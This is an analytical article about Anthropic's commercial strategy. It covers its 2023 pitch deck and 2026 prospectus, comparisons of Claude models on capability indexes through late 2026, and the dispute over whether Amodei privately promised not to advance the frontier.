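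Other critics thought that Anthropic had ignored its own incentives. Andy Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, a page of notes from April 2023, that the essay didn't really discuss what the company's founders, funders and employees stood to gain. He wrote that all of them would face enormous incentives to accelerate, so a claim that they would resist needed much more justification. He also found nothing about how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, or why those laboratories would pay attention to its safety research.

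He quoted a harsher verdict from Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. Habryka thought Anthropic's plan came down to trusting its leaders to be more careful than everyone else once AI became really dangerous. He said he could judge their character only slightly better than that of the leaders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed the previous November. Without that trust, he saw Anthropic as another competitor in an arms race.

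Matuschak's complaint is largely accurate. Anthropic came closest to discussing its incentives in an aside that its forecast of rapid progress might be "biased by our work on AI development". It warned about competitive races between companies without explaining how it would behave in one. Its refusal to publish capabilities research doesn't answer the complaint either, because a business has ordinary reasons to hide its best methods from competitors. Amodei told Patel that, for security, only a few staff knew each of the techniques that made Anthropic's training more efficient, but this secrecy also protected a commercial advantage.

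Anthropic's legal structure partly addressed the pressure to put profit ahead of its mission. Daniela Amodei said that a public benefit corporation protects leaders who put the mission first. That protection doesn't give them a reason to do so when they need billions of dollars for the next model. Dario Amodei also described a trust that would gradually gain the power to appoint most of Anthropic's board. He said traditional investors asked about the trust, and Anthropic had to talk to them about what it might do against their interests.

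## What did Anthropic tell investors?

Anthropic argued that its safety research required large models, which investors had to pay for. It explained its plans to investors in a private pitch deck in early 2023 and again in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale.

### The 2023 pitch deck

TechCrunch, a technology news site, obtained the deck and reported on it in April 2023. The public knows its contents only through that article and others based on it. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), Anthropic hoped to raise $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter a dozen major industries. It had already raised $704 million in its first two main funding rounds.

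Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a "frontier model" called Claude-Next, which would be ten times more powerful than existing models. It wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also believed the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", meaning later generations of models.

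The deck probably dates from early March 2023 or before. When it was written, Anthropic had raised half of the $300 million it was seeking at a valuation of $4.1 billion. Fast Company Middle East dates a $300 million round, probably the same one, to 9 March. Anthropic was therefore pitching Claude-Next around the time it published *Core views on AI safety*, in which it said it did not want to speed up progress.

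VentureBeat wrote that the news might shock people who still thought of Anthropic as a safety and research company. But that spring, many in the industry believed that early leaders would keep their lead. VentureBeat also quoted a Microsoft executive's internal email arguing that whoever launches first wins in the long run "just because they got started first".

Investors responded well. Spark Capital led another funding round that May. In September, Fortune (2023) reported that Amazon would invest up to $4 billion, four-fifths of the deck's two-year target.

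### The training estimate

Anthropic estimated that training Claude-Next would take about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, on tens of thousands of chips. TechCrunch described this as several orders of magnitude larger than the biggest models of the day, which would mean at least a hundredfold. It isn't clear whether the comparison came from Anthropic or the reporter.

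Either way, it was wrong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which was already on sale when TechCrunch published its article. Claude-Next would have needed about half as much. Epoch considers its GPT-4 figure imprecise, but no plausible error is large enough to make Claude-Next's training compute a hundred times GPT-4's.

Anthropic may have written the deck before GPT-4 came out, so it might not have known how much computing power OpenAI had used. But the comparison fails for older models too. Google's Minerva, from June 2022, used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the Claude-Next estimate. The gap would be hundredfold only if the largest existing model had used no more than 10²³ FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports that GPT-3 passed that level in 2020.

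The estimate also doesn't fit the $1 billion budget. Rahman and colleagues put the cost of 10²³ FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars, based on cloud prices in late 2023. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost tens of millions. Amodei has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Either most of the budget was for other things, such as experiments and staff, or Anthropic had a much larger training run in mind.

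If the 10²⁵ FLOP figure was right, Anthropic was planning to catch up with a model that OpenAI had already built, but if the budget and the promise of a tenfold improvement are better guides, it was planning to overtake everyone.

Anthropic never released a model called Claude-Next. Claude 3 Opus, announced in March 2024 and trained with about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comes closest to the training estimate. It scored almost the same as GPT-4 on Epoch's capability index, so it was far from ten times more powerful in any ordinary sense.

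### Does the deck contradict restraint?

The deck became controversial again when Anthropic announced Claude 3 and claimed it set new industry benchmarks. Some people in AI safety had believed Anthropic would stay slightly behind the frontier, and they argued about whether the company had told investors something different.

Critics doubted that Anthropic would ask investors for billions of dollars to build a product deliberately worse than its main competitor's. They thought "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" most naturally meant that Anthropic was racing to build human-level AI. One argued that if Amodei had promised investors an unbeatable lead while assuring others that he would avoid a meaningful one, he must have lied to somebody.

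Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, saw no contradiction. After a private conversation with Amodei in 2022, he expected Anthropic to build models at the frontier but release only the second-best. He argued that a company can be too far ahead for others to catch even if it doesn't release its best model.

The wording of the deck gives him some support. Anthropic wrote about the companies that *train* the best models, and those companies need not be the first to release them. It also wrote "companies" in the plural, so it may have expected a small group of winners. On this reading, investors were paying for Anthropic to be in that group.

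### The two-company argument

Gwern's argument depends on how expensive it would be to challenge the leaders. He imagined a market with two stable leaders, another company with the best model and Anthropic with the second-best. Anyone else would need to spend perhaps $10 billion on a model to beat them. The leaders could respond by cutting prices or releasing improvements they had held back, which would leave the newcomer in third place with few customers.

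An example with invented numbers shows why a newcomer might not even try. Suppose that its model costs $10 billion to train and would earn $12 billion if the two leaders did nothing. If they respond, it earns only $1 billion. The leaders have already paid to develop their unreleased models, so responding is cheap. If *p* is the probability that they do nothing, the newcomer expects to make a profit only if

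12*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) > 10,

which requires *p* to be greater than about 82%. A newcomer that expects a response will stay out. Anthropic could then be safe from new competitors without ever releasing the best model in the world.

Gwern compared this with the chipmakers Intel and AMD. He thought they had made large profits for years because any serious challenger risked provoking them into releasing improvements they had saved up.

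The argument has several weaknesses. "Anyone" would normally include OpenAI, so a reader of the deck would have had to assume an exception for existing rivals. Anthropic was also raising the money to compete with OpenAI.

It is also unclear why second place would be profitable. If two companies sell nearly identical products and compete on price, each has a reason to undercut the other until neither earns enough to pay for training. If one product is clearly better and costs about the same to run, customers have little reason to buy the other. The second company then needs a speciality, or large customers who don't want to depend on a single supplier. Anthropic did eventually find a strong market among businesses, but that didn't necessarily follow from Gwern's argument.

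Some newcomers can also afford to lose money, so the threat of bankruptcy would not deter them. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits, and a government may want its own model because it doesn't trust a foreign one.

Finally, Gwern's strategy limits only what a company releases. To deter newcomers, the second company has to keep training models as strong as the leader's, which can advance the frontier even if customers never see those models. His argument could therefore reconcile the deck with a policy of releasing second-best models. It does less to explain Amodei's 2022 remark that Anthropic "shouldn't be racing ahead", because he was talking about training.

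It is unclear whether investors would accept such a plan. They do sometimes agree to odd terms. Gwern pointed out that OpenAI had raised enormous sums while advising investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". But OpenAI was warning them that they might not be repaid, and it never told them it would hold back its best product.

Another defender thought Anthropic might have exaggerated its ambitions, as startups often do, to attract money that would otherwise have gone to less careful companies. If so, the deck would be weak evidence of Anthropic's real plans, but Anthropic would also have misled its investors.

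Gwern showed that the deck and a policy of holding back releases could both be sincere. The critics' reading is still more likely, because it needs no unstated exception for OpenAI and fits the tenfold improvement Anthropic was promising. The deck is hard to read as a plan to stay behind, though it doesn't show that Anthropic planned to release its best model first.

### What happened to the prediction

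The computing power that Anthropic planned to use for Claude-Next soon became ordinary. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, from about a dozen developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. By December 2025, the largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). That is more than 40 runs of the size planned in the deck.

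Anthropic's prediction was about the companies with the best models, and those models had grown too, so this growth doesn't refute it. xAI is a better test. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023, a few months after the deck, and in February 2025 it released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A newcomer with enough money had reached the frontier in under two years. But Anthropic had predicted that catching up would become impossible only after the 2025 and 2026 models.

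No leading company has pulled ahead of the others. The top position on Epoch's index has changed hands every couple of months on average since early 2024. If "anyone" includes existing rivals, the prediction looks wrong so far.

If the claim covers only newcomers, it is too early to tell, because the generation after the 2026 models has barely begun. Anthropic no longer seems to believe the stronger version. It warned in its public prospectus that pauses in training could leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, and a company with an unbeatable lead would not need to worry about that.

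### The 2026 prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Reuters saw a version in September, and Anthropic published the document on 26 October.

The prospectus has a gloomier tone than the earlier pitch deck, but that is weak evidence that Anthropic had changed its mind. A company can be sued for misleading statements in a prospectus, so its lawyers list everything that might go wrong. Anthropic's statements about strategy are better evidence of whether it had.

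*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that Anthropic linked its revenue to new models in its draft filing. Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'* reported that the company also acknowledged that competitive pressure pushed it to keep releasing more capable models.

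"Remaining at the frontier" is a more modest aim than getting too far ahead for competitors to catch up. But Anthropic was more explicit about releases in 2026 than in 2023. In the deck, it wrote about training the best models, which was consistent with Gwern's theory that it would keep them private. In the draft prospectus, it included frequent releases in its description of being at the frontier. A company could release models frequently and still avoid being first, but it would struggle to keep a much stronger model unreleased for long.

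| Subject | Pitch deck, early 2023 | Prospectus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive position | "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" | "remaining at the frontier of AI development" (draft) |
| Planned capability | Ten times more powerful than existing models | "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" (draft) |
| Economic effect | "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" | "transform every sector of the global economy" (draft) |
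| Danger | Not mentioned in AIwire's account | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* reports the draft's claims about capability and the economy, which are at least as bold as those in the deck. The analysis also describes a paradox in Anthropic's case to investors: the company says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, but more powerful AI is more likely to behave dangerously.

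Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reviews the public version of the S-1, the form that US companies use to register shares. By his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed at this. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow development on its own, because it wanted most of the measures Amodei had proposed to apply to the whole industry.

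### Safety as a cost

Anthropic told investors in the draft that safety work was "resource-intensive", that its returns were unclear, and that the company had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety, according to Wang and Soni. It didn't disclose how much it spent on safety. Earlier that September it had said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July, but that figure covers only one week and doesn't include how many people work on safety.

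Pauses are the clearest case of safety slowing progress. Anthropic told investors that pauses could delay revenue, and disclosed that it had already delayed pretraining a new model to improve security. Mowshowitz thought the company was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But warning investors about pauses also makes it easier to pause later, since shareholders can't easily claim they weren't told. Anthropic also warned that it might not achieve its "Company Purpose" of developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity.

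The founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on normal business, so ordinary shareholders will have no real say in how the company is run, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) pointed out. If the founders want to hold back a profitable model, other investors can't outvote them.

Anthropic's suppliers may limit its freedom more than its shareholders do. Its deals for chips, data centres and other computing could cost as much as $807 billion over ten years, according to a New York Times tally in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). That averages about $81 billion a year, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate. Some of the agreements are conditional, so the total may be lower. But Anthropic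 expects to pay Musk's SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). At that rate, it would spend the deck's $5 billion in less than two months.

Anthropic can afford a short delay between models. At the end of June 2026 it had about $132 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. A long delay would be harder to manage, because Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion whether or not it uses the computing power, and it says new models bring in the revenue.

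## When did Anthropic's released models begin to lead?

Anthropic first claimed to lead the field in March 2024, a year after it launched Claude. Outside measurements support a very narrow lead that spring and a clearer one that summer. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's releases then trailed for almost two years, until Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Another widely used index put Anthropic ahead a few weeks earlier.

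### Claude 3 and GPT-4

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic announced the Claude 3 models Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in ascending order of capability. It claimed that the family "sets new industry benchmarks" and that Opus was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Anthropic's technical document for the launch, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, lists state-of-the-art results on several tests, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU (a broad exam of academic knowledge).

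In the announcement, Anthropic's stated reason for wanting to be at the frontier was its hypothesis that "being at the frontier of AI development is the most effective way to steer" AI towards good outcomes.

Most of the results compared Opus with the first version of GPT-4, which was almost a year old. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, including a November 2023 version called gpt-4-1106-preview. Opus scored 95.0% on GSM8K (school maths), 60.1% on MATH (much harder problems) and 84.9% on HumanEval (writing short programs). The November GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on these and every other benchmark where both models had a score.

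GPQA was probably the exception. Anthropic compared Opus with GPT-4's June 2023 version on that test, and nobody had published a score for GPT-4 Turbo. Opus scored so much higher that it probably beat the later versions too.

Anthropic explained in a footnote that its table covered models already on sale whose developers had published results. It also acknowledged that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo. Those engineers had worked to optimise their prompts, which can raise a model's score without improving the model. The gap between Opus and GPT-4 Turbo may therefore have been smaller than it appeared in the table.

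GPT-4 Turbo also did better than Opus in tests by users. One person tested several models on 267 puzzles from Connections, a New York Times word game, giving partial credit for incomplete answers. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3 and the next-best model 17.7. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, voters preferred Opus to the original GPT-4 but not to GPT-4 Turbo.

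Opus was therefore better than the March 2023 version of GPT-4, about as good as the best model on sale, and possibly well behind whatever OpenAI was training. People who disagreed about whether it "pushed the frontier" were often comparing it with different models. The launch also started the dispute over whether Anthropic had broken a promise.

### Anthropic's releases on Epoch's index

Opus does slightly better on Epoch AI's index than in the benchmark-by-benchmark comparison. In a late-summer 2026 edition of the index, it scores half a point above the disputed GPT-4 Turbo. The table below uses the same edition to compare each of Anthropic's main releases with the best model any company had released before it.

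| Release | Date | Score | Best earlier release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 126.5 | GPT-4 | +0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | GPT-4o | +1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (update) | October 2024 | 134.3 | o1-mini | −2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | o1 | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | o3 | −4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.4 | o3-pro | −3.1 |
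| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | GPT-5 | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | GPT-5.4 Pro | −2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro | −4.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | Claude Fable 5 | −0.9 |

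Only three of the 13 models set a record. Claude 3 Opus lost the lead to a new GPT-4 Turbo about five weeks after Anthropic announced it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led more convincingly, beating GPT-4o by 1.2 points (about ten weeks of progress at the rate for models of that kind) and staying on top for 84 days. Only three models, all from OpenAI, have led for longer since March 2023, according to Epoch AI.

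OpenAI ended that lead in September 2024 with its first reasoning models. Anthropic's October update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was then the best non-reasoning model, but it trailed o1-mini overall.

For the next year and a half Anthropic was behind by at most 4.0 points, which is about three and a half months of progress at the faster rate seen since reasoning models appeared. A policy of releasing only second-best models would produce this pattern, but so would trying to lead and narrowly failing, and the scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

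At least part of the gap in spring 2026 came from Anthropic's decisions about release, not from weaker training. Fable 5 scored 4.8 points more than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released only 12 days earlier. That gain equals about four months of ordinary progress, so Anthropic must have made much of the improvement before it released Opus 4.8. According to ProPakistani (2026), the company described Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use. Anthropic had offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners since April.

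News reports in June treated Fable 5's result as Anthropic's first lead on the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fable 5 also scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Within a week of launch, however, Anthropic temporarily suspended customers' access to the model to comply with a US government directive.

Anthropic later restored access, and no rival beat Fable 5's score that summer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came closest, with 161.1. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which scored about 165 on Epoch's index. Two days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 167 and ended Anthropic's lead of about 12 weeks.

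### How secure were the leads?

Some of these records depend on the edition of the index, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models. It also counts any increase as a new record, however small. In the mid-2026 edition, Opus 4.6 scores 155.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro 154.7, so Opus 4.6 set a record. It would have held that record for less than a day, because OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same date. In the later edition, Opus 4.6 never led.

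Fable 5, by contrast, trails GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.3 points in the mid-2026 edition but leads it in the later one. Only the two records from 2024 appear in both editions. Even for Claude 3 Opus, the mid-2026 edition has no score for the version of GPT-4 Turbo that critics thought was better.

These differences are small compared with other oddities in the data. In the later edition, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 4.3 points lower than the March version, although OpenAI sold both under the same name. Every Anthropic lead in the table is less than a third of that size.

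Fable 5 is also hard to score. When its safeguards flag a request, Anthropic can pass the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that most evaluators used the API, where a flagged request produced a refusal. They could then retry the task with Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, recorded Opus 4.8 answering about 8% of the tasks in its index in place of Fable 5.

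That choice could decide who was ahead. On 16 June Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 60 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and Opus 4.8 alone at 56. Suppose that the index is a simple average and that Opus 4.8 does as well on the flagged tasks as on the others. If *a* is Fable 5's average on the tasks it answers itself, then

0.92*a* + 0.08 × 56 = 60,

which makes *a* about 60.3. Counting every refusal as zero would reduce the total to

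0.92 × 60.3 ≈ 55.5,

just below the score of Opus 4.8. The real index is more complicated than a simple average, so this is only a rough estimate. But it shows that a four-point lead can disappear without any change in the model. Customers who got an answer from the fallback would prefer the higher figure, while those who got refusals would have reason to prefer the lower one.

### Other measures

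The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is the main alternative to Epoch's single score. It combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and Artificial Analysis changes these tests more often than Epoch does. The best models scored around 50 in version 4.0, compared with 73 in the previous version, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Scores from different versions therefore can't show how much models have improved, but the rankings within each version are still useful.

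Anthropic does better on this index than on Epoch's, where Claude Opus 4.5 was three points behind Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder reported a near tie when version 4.0 launched, with GPT-5.2 on 50, Opus 4.5 on 49 and Gemini 3 Pro on 48.

According to a copy of the scores in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), Opus 4.8 was first with 61.4 and GPT-5.5 second with 60.2 by 7 June 2026, two days before Fable 5 came out. Opus 4.7 scored 57.3, barely above the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57.2. On these figures, Anthropic may have taken the lead in mid-April, lost it to GPT-5.5 a week later, and regained it with Opus 4.8 in late May.

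The two indexes disagree partly because they cover different products. GPT-5.5 Pro held Epoch's record that spring, three points above the ordinary GPT-5.5, but no Pro model appears near the top of the Artificial Analysis ranking. Epoch also puts the ordinary GPT-5.5 about a point ahead of Opus 4.8, so the choice of tests explains some of the disagreement too.

Anthropic's strength in practical work is probably part of the explanation. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Opus 4.8 held the record on GDPval-AA, a test of real-world work tasks, until Fable 5 beat it. At launch, Fable 5 also led a test of factual knowledge by seven points and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by more than seven.

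Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) ranked the model first on a separate index, with 75.15%. Several evaluators using different tests therefore agree that Fable 5 was at or near the top in June 2026. Their agreement is better evidence than the model's narrow margin on Epoch's index, although refusals and fallbacks complicate all of these comparisons.

METR, a research group, instead estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI compared these "time horizons" with its own index and found that both began to rise faster in 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. METR's results support Epoch's account of how fast the frontier moved, but they aren't evidence of which company was ahead.

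### How Anthropic described its models

The claims Anthropic makes when it launches models have only loosely matched its position in the rankings. The company made one of its broadest claims, about the frontier of general intelligence, in March 2024, when its lead was too small to measure reliably.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart to Fable 5, had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". This was harder to check than a claim about a public model, because independent evaluators couldn't test Mythos 5.

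Three months later, Anthropic made a more modest claim about Fable 5.1, though the model set a record on Epoch's index. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists Fable 5.1 as "our most capable model for coding and knowledge work", which compares it only with other Claude models. The company again made a comparison with the whole field for Fable 5.2, claiming it was "setting a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences".

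Claiming to set new standards was a clear change from 2022, when Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't try to create excitement about the latest advances, though every company in the industry makes such claims and they help to sell the product. In the Claude 3 announcement, which rivals could read as well as customers, Anthropic also wrote that model intelligence was nowhere near its limits and promised frequent updates over the following months.

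### The position in late 2026

In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. It scored 59, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Fable 5.1, which had briefly held Epoch's record in September, scored 49.

Google initially offered Carbon only to people working in cyber defence, so Opus 5.5 seems to have remained the highest-scoring model that ordinary customers could use, as Opus 4.8 had been while Fable 5 was unavailable in June. A company that cares about the public frontier may not think it has lost the lead when a rival's launch is restricted, but rivals deciding how much to spend probably think it has.

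Later that month Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a cheaper model, through its API and paid apps. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives its Artificial Analysis score as 61, third overall, behind two models that Google described only as larger and slower. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* gives the same score for Neon, 59 for Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Opus 5.5 therefore ranked below Neon, though Fable 5.2 may have been one of the two models above it.

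Even in coding, the ranking depended on the test. Google put Neon first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, but Opus 5.5 beat it on the programming benchmarks Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0. On the Vals Index, Neon scored 70.9% and Opus 5.5 scored 70.1%.

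## Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Nobody has produced a public text in which Anthropic promises not to advance the frontier. The claim that it made this promise rests on private conversations, most of which became widely known only after the Claude 3 launch in March 2024. In the argument that followed, one of the company's sharpest critics conceded that, as far as they knew, Anthropic had never said this publicly.

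The private accounts are good evidence that Dario Amodei described a policy of holding back releases in 2022, but weaker evidence that he promised to keep to it.

### The private accounts

Dustin Moskovitz is the most important witness because he was an early investor. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum post about Claude 3, reports that he believed Anthropic had made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". His original statement is no longer public, so readers must rely on other people's copies. His account is first-hand evidence of what he understood after talking to Amodei, but it doesn't record Amodei's words.

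Moskovitz doesn't seem to have said when they spoke. The date would help, because Anthropic would have given up much less by making this promise before it had a product on sale.

Gwern's account is also first-hand, and more detailed. He says he talked at length with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT, while Anthropic was still holding back the first Claude. He understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but give the public access only to second-best ones. It would wait for another company to raise the level of publicly available models and then catch up, to avoid fueling a race or becoming irrelevant. Gwern thought Claude 1 and Claude 2 had both fit this policy.

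He disclosed the conversation only in 2024, when Moskovitz's statement was already circulating, and he described his impression as the one everybody else seemed to have. What others were saying may have coloured his memory. But he remembered details that aren't in Moskovitz's version, which suggests he wasn't just repeating it.

Moskovitz's version allows a launch that raises the public frontier slightly, while Gwern's doesn't allow Anthropic to raise it at all. Claude 2 complied with both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led Epoch's index in the summer of 2024, breaks Gwern's version, but whether it breaks Moskovitz's depends on whether its lead counts as "meaningful". One participant in the discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* could imagine Anthropic sincerely believing that it was keeping its word, since it had raised the public frontier only slightly and hadn't made a jump like the one from GPT-2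 to GPT-3.

In November 2025, Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, reported that a third person had taken Amodei's words as a promise: Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Samin's report is second-hand, and he gave no quotation or date. FTX had bought about $500 million of Anthropic's shares, but they carried no votes with which to enforce a promise. Samin was unsure whether Gwern had understood the policy as a commitment.

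The remaining evidence is mostly anonymous. Samin wrote that Anthropic's leaders had made the same promise to prospective employees and to philanthropic investors, some of whom now think Amodei broke it. Other critics said they had heard it from Anthropic employees they did not want to name. Outsiders can't tell how many separate witnesses there are, because several of these reports may come from the same few people.

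*Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Anthropic employee Zac Hatfield-Dodds as saying that the company wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)". This supports the idea that restraint was a real aim, but an employee's description of what the company wanted is not a promise by the company.

### What Anthropic's staff replied

The fullest reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and notes that his comments do not represent the company. He had talked regularly to senior staff before joining, and never got the impression that Anthropic would refuse to advance the state of the art. As he understood it, the company wanted to think carefully about when to release models, and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. He thought it had always been clear that these were general thoughts about strategy, not commitments.

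He could recall hearing the rumour only once before the Claude 3 launch, from someone outside Anthropic who had heard it from another outsider. In the discussion under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, he attributed the belief to "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone", in which a message changes as people pass it on.

A critic answered that a different Anthropic employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022, the year before Hubinger joined, and privately sent Hubinger the quotation. Hubinger replied that he already knew the information and that the critic had described it inaccurately. The quotation is still private, so nobody else can judge who was right.

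Hubinger's evidence counts against a general promise, because someone who spoke to so many senior people would probably have heard about one. It is much weaker evidence against a private assurance to a few investors. He wasn't present for the conversations with Moskovitz or Gwern, and when a critic asked him to find out more from the company about what it had promised, he wasn't interested at the time.

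Other employees took a middle position. Several reportedly told a critic at a social event that avoiding the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, though the company might have generally been trying to avoid it a couple of years earlier. This account is second-hand and the employees are anonymous, but it fits Gwern's story better than Hubinger's. If restraint on releases was a real priority in 2022, Gwern and Moskovitz didn't imagine it, and the dispute is only about how firmly Amodei had committed to it.

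Hatfield-Dodds later responded to Samin's post as a whole. He said that he had a lot of non-public information pointing in very different directions, and that some of Samin's material came from people he knew to have lied about Anthropic. He didn't say whether the report about Singh came from one of those people.

The closest thing to a company position is another second-hand report. A participant in the discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* said they had asked Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic reportedly said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release. The participant didn't say who at Anthropic had answered.

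If the report is accurate, Anthropic had no such policy by mid-2024, though it may have had one in 2022. The report also weakens a common defence of the Claude 3 launch, that the model was too close to GPT-4 Turbo to count as an advance. Independent tests support that defence, but Anthropic apparently thought Claude 3 was better.

As of December 2026, Anthropic doesn't appear to have made any official statement on the alleged promise. In the podcast remarks about 2022 quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei mentioned neither a wider policy nor an assurance to investors.

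### A test for a commitment

People on both sides often used "commitment", "policy" and "impression" as if they meant the same thing. A statement is a commitment if it meets four conditions. The speaker must say explicitly that they will or won't do something, not just express a hope or a motive. The statement must be specific enough for someone to tell when the speaker has broken it. The speaker must have the authority to bind the company. The speaker must also intend the listener to rely on the statement, or have good reason to know that the listener will.

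| Statement | Evidence | Explicit? | Specific? | Authority? | Meant to be relied on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2022: Anthropic "shouldn't be racing ahead" | Public | No, an opinion | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Hatfield-Dodds: Anthropic wants to avoid advancing capabilities | Public | No, an aim | No | No | No |
| Amodei to Gwern, October 2022: release only second-best models | First-hand | Unclear, perhaps only a description | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
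| Amodei to Moskovitz, date unknown: no launch that meaningfully advances the frontier | First-hand | Yes, as Moskovitz understood it | Partly | Yes | Probably |
| Amodei to Singh, date unknown: the same | Second-hand | Yes, according to Samin | Unknown | Yes | Probably |
| Remarks by Anthropic staff, around 2022 | Anonymous | Disputed | Unknown | Doubtful | Unclear |
| *Core views*, March 2023: no wish to speed up capabilities progress | Public | No, a motive | No | Yes | Only about publishing research |
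| *Core views*, March 2023: "must make every effort" not to speed up dangerous deployment | Public | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| *Core views*, March 2023: releasing Claude because the gap is smaller | Public | No, a reason for one decision | Partly | Yes | No |
| Amodei, August 2023: "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier" | Public | No | No | Yes | No |

None of the public statements meets all four conditions. The line about making every effort is the closest, since it is explicit and comes from the company itself, but nobody could say which release would break it.

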